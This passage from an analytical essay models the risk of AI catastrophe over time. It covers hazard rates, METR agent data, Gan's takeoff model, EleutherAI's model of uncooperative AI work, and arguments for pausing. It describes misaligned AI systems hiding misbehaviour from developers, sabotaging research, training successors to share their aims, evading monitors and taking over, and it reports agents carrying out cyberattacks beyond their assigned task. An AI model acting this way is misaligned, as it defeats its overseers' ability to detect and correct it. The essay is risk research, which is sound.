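| 10 | 1.0% | 65.1% | 33.1% | 40.4% |
| 20 | 2.0% | 87.8% | 44.9% | 64.5% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 99.5% | 52.2% | 92.5% |

The average rate gives the right answer for one year and an increasingly wrong one after that. A world with the high rate has probably been lost after 20 years, so further years at that rate add very little. Using the average rate spreads the danger evenly over all worlds, including those with very little. Two forecasters who both put this year's risk at 5.05 per cent can therefore differ by 20 percentage points on the total risk over the next 20 years, just because one is sure of the rate and the other is not.

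About 99 per cent of low-rate worlds go ten years without a catastrophe, compared with 34.9 per cent of high-rate worlds. If the two kinds were equally common at the start, high-rate worlds make up 34.9/(34.9 + 99.0), or 26 per cent, of the remaining worlds. After ten safe years, the chance of catastrophe in year eleven is therefore 0.26 × 10% + 0.74 × 0.1%, or 2.7 per cent.

The estimate has nearly halved because people have learned that they are probably in the safer kind of world. Neither kind has become any safer, and if they are in the more dangerous kind, next year's chance is still 10 per cent. The survival formula does work if each year's chance takes account of the safe years before it. The chance is then 5.05 per cent for the first year, 4.79 per cent for the second and so on. Multiplying the yearly survival chances and subtracting the result from one gives the same 44.9 per cent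 as the table.

### What safe years can rule out

Ten safe years are strong evidence in this example because it allows only two possible rates, but they are weak evidence without that assumption. Even if the yearly chance of catastrophe were 25.9 per cent, there would be a 5 per cent chance of getting through ten years unharmed. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, ten safe years therefore rule out only yearly chances above about 26 per cent. It would take 59 safe years to rule out yearly chances above 5 per cent, and 299 to rule out those above 1 per cent. After ten safe years, someone who began by treating every yearly chance between 0 and 100 per cent as equally likely would still put the chance of catastrophe in year eleven at 8.3 per cent.

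Even these bounds assume that the danger is the same every year. We learn little about strong AI systems from safe years with weaker ones. Suppose that the rates of 0.1 and 10 per cent apply only to human-level systems, and that weaker systems carry a tenth of the danger in either kind of world. Ten safe years with the weaker systems then lower the probability of the high rate from 50 to 47.5 per cent. It would fall to 26 per cent if the weaker systems were as dangerous as human-level ones. If the weaker systems cannot cause a catastrophe at all, ten safe years are certain in both kinds of world, so the probability stays at 50 per cent.

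Good behaviour by stronger systems may also be weak evidence of safety, because unsafe systems may behave just as well. Carlsmith points out that a more capable system, whatever its aims, is better at working out what its developers want to see and which attempts to gain power they would catch. Visible misbehaviour could then become rarer without the systems becoming safer. A system with long-term aims might also behave well for years after its release because an open bid for power is not yet worth the risk.

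### A measured case: AI agents that fail at tasks

The research organisation METR tests AI agents, which are systems that carry out many steps on their own, on tasks mostly in software and AI research. This has given researchers a large number of runs to study. METR measures the length of each task by how long a human needs to do it. Failure here only means that the agent did not complete the task, not that it caused a catastrophe, and an agent that rarely fails may well be more dangerous. But the data are useful because the hazard of failure appears to fall the longer an agent goes without failing.

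Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest explanation of METR's results, a constant chance of failure for each minute the task would take a human. Doubling the length of a task then squares the chance of success, and each agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data he used, this was 59 minutes. Under a constant hazard, it would succeed 80 per cent of the time on 19-minute tasks. METR's estimate was 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data.

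In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up this hypothesis after seeing a new analysis of METR's data. It used a Weibull curve, in which the chance of success on a task of length t is

S(t) = e^(−(t/λ)^k)

Here λ sets the time scale and k sets the shape. The hazard is constant if k is 1, rises during the task if k is above 1, and falls if k is below 1. For every AI model, k was significantly below 1. It was typically about 0.6, at which the hazard falls by 24 per cent each time the length doubles. For humans k was about 0.37, so the hazard fell more steeply.

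With k at 0.6, an agent succeeds on 35 per cent of tasks twice as long as its half-life, compared with 25 per cent under a constant hazard. On tasks ten times as long, it succeeds 6 per cent of the time instead of 0.1 per cent. But it does worse on tasks shorter than its half-life, and to succeed 99 per cent of the time it needs tasks less than a thousandth as long as its half-life. The log-logistic curve, which METR uses, fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, and its estimate of the task length for 99 per cent success is about 20 times as long. Ord calls such figures deeply uncertain. Two curves that nearly match in the middle of the data can still give very different chances of the rare failures that matter for catastrophe.

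As the two-rate example suggests, these fits could reflect differences between tasks rather than an agent becoming more reliable as it gets further into a task. If some tasks are harder per minute than others, the hazard for the whole collection can fall with length even though each task's hazard is constant. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a mixture of tasks with constant hazards can produce any Weibull curve with k below 1, and so can a mixture of tasks whose hazards rise. In one simulation, Zhao gave every task a constant hazard, varied the difficulty, and got a fitted k of 0.53.

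Zhao's solution is to run the agent on the same task more than once. If the hazard is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task of the same kind. If the hazard falls during a task, the second hour is easier than the first, so two successes at the one-hour task are less likely than one at the two-hour task. If the hazard rises, the two successes are more likely. In METR's data, Zhao found no model with a clearly falling hazard. In an older release of the data, the results for the five frontier models suggested a rising hazard. In a newer release, the answer depended on how METR had obtained the human completion times. The test assumes that the runs are independent, that long and short tasks have the same mix of difficulty, and that a long task is like a short one continued. Zhao cannot check these assumptions with METR's data, and notes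 that the apparent rise might only mean that human completion time is a loose measure of difficulty.

A hazard rate should count only the runs still on track, so a fall in average accuracy per step does not by itself show that the hazard rises. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, gave artificial multi-step tasks to nine models, most of them small or fairly old. In long runs, average accuracy per step fell from 58 per cent in the first third to 44 per cent in the last third, and Mittal concludes that the hazard rises. But the agents rarely recovered from a mistake, so some, and perhaps all, of the fall may come from runs that had already gone wrong.

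*Beyond pass@1* (2026), a study of ten models, also argues that reliability falls faster than it would under a constant hazard, because agents persist in their errors. One model succeeded on 75.8 per cent of short tasks and 22.2 per cent of tasks about four times as long, where a constant hazard would give 33 per cent. But the average over all ten models fell much more slowly, from 76.3 to 50.5 per cent. This could be another effect of mixing, since the average combines strong and weak models.

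Zhao's test needs repeated runs, but the world will go through the transition to human-level AI only once. After a long safe period, people could not run a comparable test to tell whether the danger had been falling or had been low from the start.

### Events that change later hazards

Events in one year can also change the danger in the next. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 2 per cent a year, and each year without a catastrophe has a 20 per cent chance of a serious but survivable AI accident. If accidents have no effect on later danger, the ten-year total is 18.3 per cent, as in the simple formula. If the first accident halves the yearly chance of catastrophe from then on, the total falls to 13.5 per cent, and if it doubles that chance, the total rises to 27.0 per cent.

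There are reasons to expect the yearly risk to fall. Carlsmith thinks weaker systems are more likely to misbehave in ways that people notice and can correct, which he calls "warning shots". A serious one could lead to product recalls, new laws and international agreements. People have held back from technologies before. Nuclear accidents contributed to a large reduction in the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States, and scientists have not gone ahead with human cloning. One respondent to Soares similarly argues that he leaves out the possibility of a warning followed by a huge effort to avert disaster.

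Carlsmith nevertheless thinks it too optimistic to rely on warnings. Developers may recognize a problem without solving it, and a quick fix may hide it. For example, penalizing an AI system for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies that people would detect. As systems improve, they may show fewer warning signs even if nobody has fixed the underlying fault. Some developers will carry on despite warnings because they think the risk is lower than others do or are more willing to take it. Carlsmith compares this to climate change, which is still getting worse although scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s. Soares is even more pessimistic because he regards the pandemic as a warning that governments failed to use.

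A warning is also evidence about how dangerous the systems already were. If a warning in the two-rate example is ten times as likely under the high rate as under the low one, seeing one raises the probability of the high rate from 50 to 91 per cent, and the estimated chance of catastrophe next year from 5.05 to 9.1 per cent. If governments and companies respond by halving the danger, the estimate falls to 4.5 per cent, only slightly below where it started. A weaker response could reduce the real danger and still leave the estimate higher than it was before the warning.

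Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes how smaller harms could make later ones more dangerous. She argues that most writers on the subject have a "decisive" catastrophe in mind, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system. Her "accumulative" hypothesis is that many lesser harms gradually weaken institutions, markets and public trust, until a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes a permanent collapse. This collapse is different from a loss of control over AI, and it does not require a superintelligence.

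To illustrate, she imagines a world in 2040 where AI-generated propaganda has made rational public debate nearly impossible, automation has eliminated almost 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and mass surveillance has eroded trust in governments. An AI-driven cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Financial markets collapse, disinformation hampers the response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. In her account, none of the earlier harms is an existential threat alone, but together they leave the world unable to recover from the blackouts.

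Kasirzadeh assigns no probabilities, but her hypothesis can be put in terms of hazards. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a major shock each year. If society stays resilient and 2 per cent of shocks lead to collapse, the chance of collapse over ten years is 2.0 per cent. If resilience erodes and that share rises by two percentage points a year, from 2 to 20 per cent, the ten-year chance is 10.5 per cent. The shocks are no more frequent or severe in the second case, so anyone counting only shocks would miss the growing danger. This fits Kasirzadeh's proposal to monitor many sectors for signs of weakening, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system.

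One objection is that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity or its prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and gives Covid-19 as an example of how a crisis in one region can quickly spread to the rest. But most economies recovered from the pandemic, so it is better evidence that crises spread than that they cause permanent collapse. Another objection is that the hypothesis is too complex to yield predictions. She answers that the real world is complex too, and that researchers should simulate these interactions. That is a reasonable research programme, but until it produces results, nobody can say how fast resilience erodes or how much of it recovers between shocks.

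The accumulative and decisive routes can also interact. Carlsmith suggests that a misaligned system might behave well until other systems had disrupted society enough to make a bid for power worthwhile. That erosion would then raise the chances of both collapse and losing control.

A single accident could both prompt new safety rules and weaken public trust, and nobody knows which effect would be larger. Both effects would take time. Carlsmith expects warnings to do less good if AI capabilities rise quickly, because researchers and governments will have less time to learn from them. For example, if a new law takes two years to come into effect, one prompted by an accident at the start of an eighteen-month takeoff would come into effect six months after the takeoff ended.

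## A worked scenario: why the danger concentrates near the end

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project gave an example of a takeoff that nobody slows down, in which the takeoff lasts 18 months and AI systems have a 75 per cent chance of irreversibly taking over during it. The group gives these figures "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about how fast takeoff would be and how hard it is to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The 75 per cent is therefore an illustrative judgment, with no data or model behind it. Gan built a month-by-month model around this judgment, and his results are what it implies if his other assumptions are right.

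A 75 per cent chance of catastrophe leaves a 25 per cent chance of avoiding it, so the cumulative hazard H is −ln(0.25), or 1.386. Spread evenly over 18 months, that is 0.077 a month, which means a 7.4 per cent chance of catastrophe each month if none has happened yet. But the risk is unlikely to be spread evenly. The AI Futures Project expects that the early stages of takeoff might carry less risk than the later ones. In Gan's model, the hazard rate starts at about a sixteenth of the average and ends at more than 15 times the average.

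### From computing power to a hazard curve

Gan measures capability with an index, F, which is 0 at the Automated Coder and 1 at top-expert-dominating AI. At full speed, an AI company uses 45 per cent of its computing power to serve customers, 50 per cent for capability research and 5 per cent for safety research.

The company's computing power doubles every six months, so it grows eightfold during the takeoff. Quadrupling computing power only doubles the speed of research, so the eightfold increase makes research 2.8 times as fast.

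Better AI models also speed up the research. Gan assumes that top-expert-dominating AI does research ten times as fast as the Automated Coder with the same computing power. Together, the two effects make research 28 times as fast at the end as at the start. In symbols,

pace = θ × 10^F × √(computing power used for capability research)

where θ is a constant chosen to make the takeoff last 18 months. The 10^F term creates a feedback loop, since each gain in capability speeds up the research that leads to the next one. As a result, capability takes 15.1 months to get halfway and only 2.9 months to cover the other half.

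The hazard rate at any moment is then

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × pace] × e^(−S)

Here h(F) is the state hazard per month at capability F. k(F) is the step hazard per unit of capability gained, so multiplying it by the pace gives a monthly figure. S is safety knowledge, which lowers both hazards in the same proportion. Adding 0.693 to S halves both.

With 5 per cent of computing power going to safety research, S grows by 0.086 a month, so each month of research cuts all later hazard by 8.3 per cent. By the end of the takeoff S is 1.55, and the hazard is about a fifth of what it would have been without safety research. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is in these terms, so Gan infers the figure from the AI Futures Project's guess about how much regulation could lower the 75 per cent.

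He also works backwards to find h and k. He assumes that the hazard per unit of capability at full speed, after allowing for safety knowledge, grows ninefold over the takeoff, as 0.381 × 9^F. The area under this curve between F = 0 and F = 1 is 1.386, as the 75 per cent requires. He then splits the hazard equally between state hazard and step hazard at every point. The 75 per cent is therefore an assumption of the model rather than a result, and so is the division of the danger between the lower and upper halves of the capability range. The factor 9^F rises by 2 in the lower half, from 1 to 3, and by 6 in the upper half, from 3 to 9. The area under an exponential curve is proportional to the rise in its height, so the upper half contains three times as much hazard as the lower half.

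The table follows the takeoff over time. Gan reports the first and last hazard rates, and the figures in between come from his formulas.

| Month | Capability (F) | Hazard rate per month | Share of H so far | Chance of catastrophe so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0047 | 0% | 0% |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 3% | 4% |
| 12 | 0.29 | 0.035 | 11% | 15% |
| 15 | 0.49 | 0.10 | 24% | 29% |
| 17 | 0.75 | 0.37 | 52% | 52% |
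| 18 | 1 | 1.20 | 100% | 75% |

The first 12 of the 18 months carry only 11 per cent of the total hazard. Three quarters of it falls in the last three months, and nearly half in the last month alone. If the world gets through the first 17 months without a catastrophe, it still faces a 48 per cent chance of one in month 18.

### Faster progress and more dangerous progress

The hazard rate is about 255 times as high at the end as at the start. A factor of 28 comes from the faster pace of research, and a factor of 9 from the greater danger of each unit of capability. A reader could accept either assumption without the other.

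If the danger per unit of capability stayed constant, half of the hazard would still fall in the last three months, because half of the progress happens then. The next table shows how the share of H in those months depends on each assumption. The takeoff lasts 18 months in every case.

| What speeds up research | Constant danger per unit of capability | Danger per unit grows ninefold |
|---|---|---|
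| Nothing (steady progress) | 17% | 34% |
| More computing power only | 25% | 47% |
| More computing power and better AI | 51% | 76% |

Feedback from better AI shortens the upper half of the capability range to three months, from the nearly seven it would take with computing power alone. Someone who doubts that AI will make AI research ten times as fast should therefore expect a flatter curve, even if they agree with Gan about how dangerous the later systems are.

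Gan varies many of his assumptions, but not the ninefold rise. With the full speed-up in research, a threefold rise would put 64 per cent of the hazard in the last three months, and an 81-fold rise would put 90 per cent there. The result is less sensitive to the size of the rise than one might expect, because fast progress already puts half the hazard in those months.

The meaning of "constant danger" also depends on how we measure capability. Equal steps on the capability index multiply the speed of research by equal amounts, so the halfway point comes when better AI has made research about three times as fast. If we measured capability by the speedup itself, the halfway point would come when research is 5.5 times as fast. The company reaches that speed about a month before the end, so constant danger per unit on that scale would put half of the hazard in the final month.

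A more serious complication is that half of the hazard is state hazard, which depends on time. When research is 28 times as fast, the company spends a twenty-eighth as long at each level of capability. For the state hazard per unit of capability to stay constant, a month with the final system must be 28 times as dangerous as a month with the Automated Coder. Including the ninefold rise, it must be 255 times as dangerous.

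Those are strong assumptions about the systems themselves. If instead all the danger is state hazard, and a month with the final system is nine times as dangerous as a month with the Automated Coder, the last three months contain about 39 per cent of the hazard. If the hazard is flatter still, with half spread evenly over the months and half evenly over the advances in capability, they contain 34 per cent. That is twice their share of the time, but less than half the share Gan finds.

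### Lower totals, a slower takeoff and a longer danger

Other forecasters and surveys of AI researchers give totals well below 75 per cent, so Gan reruns the scenario at 25, 10 and 5 per cent. Every hazard shrinks in the same proportion, so the curve keeps its shape.

| Total probability | H | Hazard rate at the start | Hazard rate at the end | Chance of catastrophe in the last three months, if none before |
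|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.386 | 0.0047 | 1.20 | 65% |
| 25% | 0.288 | 0.0010 | 0.25 | 20% |
| 10% | 0.105 | 0.0004 | 0.09 | 8% |
| 5% | 0.051 | 0.0002 | 0.04 | 4% |

Even in the 10 per cent version, the final hazard rate is higher than the average rate in the 75 per cent version. A moderate total can therefore include a short period of severe danger. The reruns all use the same curve, so they do not test whether the danger concentrates near the end.

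Gan also models a 36-month takeoff, which he considers slow. The AI Futures Project's published forecasts for this stretch have medians of 9 to 18 months, but the forecasters' 90th percentiles run from 3.6 to 15.5 years, which leaves a real chance of a takeoff much longer than either one he models.

With twice as much time, computing power grows 64-fold instead of eightfold, so progress accelerates even more. Capability crosses the upper half of its range in the last 4.1 months, 11 per cent of the period. The first 18 months contain less than 4 per cent of the hazard. The hazard rate at the end is 0.88 a month, lower than in the faster takeoff but still 23 times the average over this longer period.

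This rerun shows that a longer takeoff need not spread the danger more evenly, because if AI speeds up its own development, most of the extra time comes early, while the systems are weak. The rerun keeps the total risk at 75 per cent, so it cannot show whether a slower takeoff is safer.

The end point matters more than the length. The 75 per cent covers the takeoff alone. In one variant, Gan lets the state hazard continue after the takeoff from its final level, falling by 8.3 per cent a month (halving about every eight months) as safety research goes on, and he keeps the total chance of catastrophe across both periods at 75 per cent. About 83 per cent of the hazard then comes after the takeoff, and the chance of catastrophe during the takeoff drops to 21 per cent. The last three months of the takeoff contain 13 per cent of all the hazard. In a milder variant, where a quarter of the hazard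 comes after the takeoff, those three months contain 57 per cent.

If the 75 per cent instead covers the takeoff alone, the aftermath adds a further H of about 6.9, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is roughly one in 4,000. Hardly anyone would accept that figure, so someone who accepts 75 per cent for the takeoff has to believe that the danger drops sharply once it ends. Help from a top-expert-dominating AI, the reason Gan suggests, might cause that drop, but such a system would have to be far safer to keep running than the nearly identical system of the week before.

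### Why later systems might be much more dangerous

Gan assumes that the danger rises with capability because he expects stronger models to develop unintended aims more often and to have a better chance of breaking free of human control.

A takeover requires an attempt that succeeds, and a weak system's attempt would probably fail. If the chance of an attempt and the chance that it succeeds both tripled over the takeoff, the chance of a takeover would grow ninefold. The chance of success could easily more than triple, because the Automated Coder mainly has to be good at software, while top-expert-dominating AI is also at least as good as the best people at persuasion, strategy and science.

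Gan expects more attempts because unintended goals become more likely. EleutherAI, a research group known for its open AI models, adds that developers will let more advanced systems pursue broader aims with less supervision. In its example, a system asked to build an AI that scores well on a set of benchmarks has little reason to break other rules. But a system asked to build an AI that increases the company's share of the market for AI agents may find that honesty, careful risk assessments and even obeying the law get in the way. Broader tasks produce more conflicts between the system's goal and the limits its developers have set.

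People may also find it harder to check what the systems are doing. EleutherAI points out that it is fairly easy to evaluate an assistant that completes a few well-defined tasks, but much harder to evaluate an autonomous research organisation. AI systems could supervise each other, but that can fail too. In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario from the AI Futures Project, Agent-3 supervises the training of its successor, Agent-4, but cannot follow Agent-4's internal reasoning any better than humans can follow Agent-3's.

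Another concern is how quickly each AI system replaces the last. Once AI systems do most AI research, a misaligned one could sabotage the work or train the next model to share its aims. The AI Futures Project wants to delay that point, partly for this reason. In Gan's scenario, the company makes as much progress in the last month as in the first eleven. A six-week test would be useful at the beginning, but near the end the company would replace the system before the test was finished.

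This last argument partly overlaps with the factor of 28, which already counts the extra advances made in each month. It supports a further increase only if rushing makes each advance more dangerous, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe with an exponent ζ above 1. Gan's step hazard leaves this effect out, so only the other reasons can support his ninefold rise. They make a rise plausible, but none of them shows that it should be ninefold rather than threefold or thirtyfold.

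### The case for a flatter curve

Better AI systems may also make people safer. The AI Futures Project thinks time late in the takeoff is especially valuable because the systems available by then are clever enough to help with alignment and governance. Gan's main scenario includes safety research but assumes its productivity stays constant. In his model, the danger per unit of capability rises ninefold with safety research, compared with 42-fold without it. If stronger models made safety research more productive and the underlying danger were the same, the rise would be smaller. But AI help only reduces the danger if people can trust the work of systems they are increasingly unable to check.

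The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case for gradual change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform society because people and organisations adapted slowly. They expect the same of AI, particularly where mistakes are dangerous and rules are strict. They also distinguish capability from power. An extremely capable system may still have little influence unless people give it access to money, machinery or important decisions. Companies and governments can limit that access, monitor what systems do and build in fail-safes, as they do with other technologies.

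If they are right, both assumptions behind the steep curve look doubtful. Slow adaptation would leave years between a system's invention and its use in places where it could do irreversible harm. And if power depends on access, the danger need not grow ninefold just because the systems become more capable.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest for dangers that depend on widespread use. It is weaker for a takeoff inside an AI company, because the company can put a new model to work on its own research without waiting for hospitals, banks or armies to adopt it. A model used this way also gets access to the company's code and the training of the next model. Whether the danger stays flat then depends on how carefully a few companies restrict their own systems while racing each other. Their proposed safeguards would help against such a takeoff, but slow adoption elsewhere would not.

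There is also a statistical argument against assuming a steep rise. EleutherAI's model assumes that AI development accidentally produces badly behaved systems at a constant rate. The group accepts that broader aims could raise this rate. But its estimate of the current rate draws partly on tests that deliberately give systems reasons to misbehave, so the estimate already reflects some of the conflicts that people expect to become more common. Without evidence that more capable systems handle such conflicts worse, the group prefers to keep the rate constant.

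### Losing control without a sudden break

The model that EleutherAI built on this assumption describes a gradual loss of control. It divides the AI work that goes into building future AI into two pools. Cooperative work tends to produce successors that people can oversee and correct. Uncooperative work tends to produce successors that are harder to oversee and that pass on the same tendency. If q is the uncooperative share of all this work, then

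q′ = 1.75 × (uncooperative share of new production − q)

Here q′ is the change in q while total AI work grows by a factor of e (about 2.72). The 1.75 reflects how quickly new systems replace old ones. The share rises whenever new production is less cooperative than the existing pool.

New uncooperative work has two sources. About 6 per cent of cooperative work accidentally produces it, which the group calls leakage, and existing uncooperative work reproduces itself. Monitoring initially catches half of the uncooperative behaviour, and developers fix a little over half of what it catches. Uncooperative systems also develop ways to avoid detection.

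On the central estimates, the uncooperative share starts at 5 per cent and eventually settles at about 25 per cent. It passes 10 per cent when AI contributes about ten times as much as humans to building AI. EleutherAI treats 10 per cent as the start of high risk, though it admits that the threshold is somewhat arbitrary. If AI work keeps growing at its current estimated rate, the share passes this threshold about 1.4 years after AI and human contributions become equal. Control depends on whether monitoring keeps up over the whole period rather than on any single moment, including the point of equality.

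The speed of takeoff does not appear in the equations, because the model tracks growth in AI work instead of time. A fast takeoff goes through the same stages as a slow one, in the same order, but sooner. This agrees with half of Gan's explanation, since any danger that comes with progress will be concentrated in the months when progress is fastest.

The model's implications for the other half, the growing danger of each advance, are less clear. EleutherAI calculates the share of AI work that is uncooperative but does not convert it into a chance of takeover. The share only doubles between today and the point where it reaches 10 per cent, but the total amount of AI work grows about 50-fold, so the amount of uncooperative work grows about 100-fold. The danger rises slowly if it depends on the share, but steeply if it depends on the absolute amount, even though the average system's behaviour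 has barely changed.

The results also vary widely with the inputs. When EleutherAI drew the uncertain inputs at random, the uncooperative share ended below 10 per cent in 35 per cent of cases. Among the cases where it ended above 20 per cent, the fastest tenth passed that level at about the time AI and human contributions became equal, and the slowest quarter passed it only after AI was contributing more than 200 times as much as humans. The model also treats all misbehaviour as able to spread to later systems, which is not true today. If only a tenth of it could spread, the share would end at about 1.5 per cent instead of 25 per cent.

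The smoothness depends on a constant leakage rate. In *AI 2027*, Agent-3 is sometimes unreliable, but Agent-4 works against its developers. When EleutherAI represents this jump by suddenly raising leakage to 90 per cent, uncooperative systems do nearly all of the work by the time AI contributes a hundred times as much as humans. The group suspects that leakage would actually change more than in its own model but less than in *AI 2027*. Temporary swings would also make matters worse. When the group let leakage and the spread of uncooperative behaviour vary over time, the proportion of cases that stayed below 10 per cent fell from 35 per cent to between 20 and 29 per cent, depending on how large and extreme the swings were.

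A sudden jump would at least be easier to notice, because new uncooperative systems need time to develop ways of hiding, so observed misbehaviour would rise before it fell again. A slow deterioration might not produce this rise. Observed misbehaviour is still informative in most of the simulations. If it is no higher than today when AI and human contributions become equal, the chance of staying below 10 per cent rises from 35 to 60 per cent, and if it is higher, the chance falls to 29 per cent. The same test is more informative by the time AI contributes five times as much as humans, when the chance is 79 per cent if misbehaviour is no higher than today and 22 per cent if it is higher. But every good path in the sample has a bad one whose observed misbehaviour stays within two percentage points of it, so a clean record never proves that development is safe.

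Waiting for the clearer reading is risky if progress accelerates as in Gan's scenario. Halfway through the capability range, the cumulative chance of catastrophe is 29 per cent, and less than three months remain to respond to anything the monitoring has found.

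## What delay and risk ceilings do to the total

A company that postpones its next AI system goes on running the systems it already has, and those carry some danger every month. In the same month, its safety researchers may learn something that makes every later system safer. Gan sets the two effects against each other. For a short delay, the cumulative hazard saved per month is

m × A − w

Delay lowers the total risk as long as m × A is larger than w, where m is the safety knowledge gained in a month, A is the hazard still ahead if development goes on as planned, and w is the hazard of pausing. Only state hazard counts towards w, because capability does not advance during a pause.

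At the start of the full-speed takeoff, m is 0.086, A is the full 1.386 and w is only 0.002, so a month's delay saves 0.117. The saving then shrinks because less hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce and the systems in use become more dangerous. Gan reports the initial saving and that it turns negative at month 15.9. The other figures in the table follow from his formulas.

| Month | Hazard still ahead (A) | Later hazard removed (m × A) | Hazard of standing still (w) | Net saving |
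|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.39 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.117 |
| 12 | 1.23 | 0.106 | 0.018 | 0.088 |
| 15 | 1.05 | 0.090 | 0.051 | 0.039 |
| 17 | 0.66 | 0.057 | 0.183 | −0.126 |

These figures assume that the company keeps 5 per cent of its computing power in safety research while it waits. If it also moves the 50 per cent it had been using for capability research into safety research, it has eleven times the computing power for safety, but knowledge grows only 2.16 times as fast because Gan assumes diminishing returns. A month of delay at the start then saves 0.255, and further delay is worthwhile until month 16.7. If the company instead uses all its computing power to serve customers, it still learns a little from watching its systems in use, but delay stops being worthwhile at month 14.8.

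In Gan's main result, the company pauses for a year at the Automated Coder and moves its capability researchers' computing power to safety. The safety knowledge gained cuts all later hazard to about a ninth, from 1.386 to 0.149, and the year of waiting adds 0.011. The total probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 15 per cent. After the pause, the company makes the same advances at the same speed, a year later than it otherwise would have.

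The 15 per cent depends on how productive safety research is, which Gan infers from the AI Futures Project's guess that regulation might cut the 75 per cent to about 40. He treats the regulation as a one-year pause with the usual amount of safety research, and works out how productive the research must be to give 40. If research is half as productive and the full-speed total is still 75 per cent, his formulas give 38 per cent for the pause that otherwise gives 15. At a quarter of the productivity, they give 56. If safety research achieves nothing, the total rises only slightly, to 76 per cent, because the pause comes early, when the AI is an Automated Coder that is not very dangerous in this scenario.

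### When to take the year

Safety research may become more productive during the takeoff, and a method that works on the Automated Coder may fail on its successors. Gan's main scenario leaves out both possibilities, so he reruns the one-year pause with each.

| Productivity of safety research | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to start | Total if the pause starts at once | Total if it starts in the best month |
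|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Triples over the takeoff | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Constant | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Triples over the takeoff | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Losing half the knowledge raises the total risk far more than choosing the wrong month. After that loss, a year's work that would have cut the final system's hazard ninefold cuts it only threefold. Even in the last row, waiting for the best month lowers the total by only three percentage points.

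Safety research becomes more productive as capability rises, but not soon enough to justify waiting, because capability barely moves in the first year. By month 15, a quarter of the hazard has already passed. Compared with the start, safety research is then about 1.7 times as productive, but holding capability at its current level is over 20 times as dangerous. The case for waiting would be stronger if productivity jumped when a particular kind of system became available.

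### Bostrom's case for a late pause

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) expects such a jump. He argues that before artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, researchers have to work on weaker systems and hope that their methods carry over. Once it exists, they can test the actual system under controlled conditions and use it to help with the work. He assumes a few weeks or months of very rapid safety progress, followed by about a year of fast progress. The pace then returns to roughly what it was before AGI, and eventually becomes very slow. For many of the parameter values he tries, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it widely.

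Unlike Gan, he asks what would give people alive today the longest and best lives, and he leaves out future generations. People have about 40 years left on average, and he supposes that a successful superintelligence could extend this to 1,400. On those numbers, launching at once increases life expectancy whenever the chance that everyone dies is below 97 per cent, since even a 3 per cent chance of 1,400 years gives an average of 42 years. Waiting can still be better because safety improves in the meantime, but about one person in 40 dies each year before the benefits arrive.

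Damon Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) weighs safety progress against other dangers to humanity. In the model, waiting is worthwhile as long as another year would improve the odds of a safe launch by more than the background danger would reduce the odds of surviving that year. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational to accept an AI risk of a few per cent.

Bostrom finds that an early launch is best when safety progress is either very fast or very slow, because fast progress soon makes a system safe enough and slow progress makes waiting pointless. Intermediate rates of progress call for the longest delays, though most of these are still under ten years. He also models safety tests whose results decide the launch date. A system with a 50 per cent chance of causing catastrophe fails each test half the time, so the tests can identify a very dangerous system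 but can hardly distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. The best policy is to launch early after repeated passes and wait after failures, which a fixed delay does not allow.

Ordinary mortality makes little difference to Gan's result. One death per 40 people a year adds about 0.002 to the harm from a month's delay, compared with a 0.117 reduction in cumulative hazard. On his figures, an early pause would pass Bostrom's test too. The two aims can favour different choices when the danger is small. If the full-speed total were 5 per cent, a month's delay with the usual safety research would reduce cumulative hazard by only about 0.004. Mortality and the 3 per cent discount rate that Bostrom often uses would roughly cancel that reduction.

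A larger disagreement is over how dangerous a finished system is before anyone deploys it. Bostrom treats the launch as the main risk. In one variant, near-AGI systems make the world more dangerous, but they only double the death rate, to about 0.004 a month. Pausing with Gan's final system carries a hazard of 0.60 a month, more than a hundred times as much. To justify a pause at month 17, safety research would have to remove 24 per cent of the later hazard each month, compared with 8.3 per cent in Gan's scenario. A burst of progress like Bostrom's might achieve that, but a late pause also works only if a company can contain a system as capable as the best human experts while testing it.

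*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* has also drawn ethical criticism. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads it as an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom told a critic in the paper's LessWrong discussion that he would not argue that counting only existing people is correct, and that he was examining one part of a more complicated ethical view. Someone who also cares about future generations would accept much longer delays, because the deaths of people now alive would be a far smaller part of what is at stake.

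### Amodei's extra year or two

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called in September for AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he changed his mind because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors and OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks beyond their assigned task. He believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities "could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong" if companies used the time to advance alignment.

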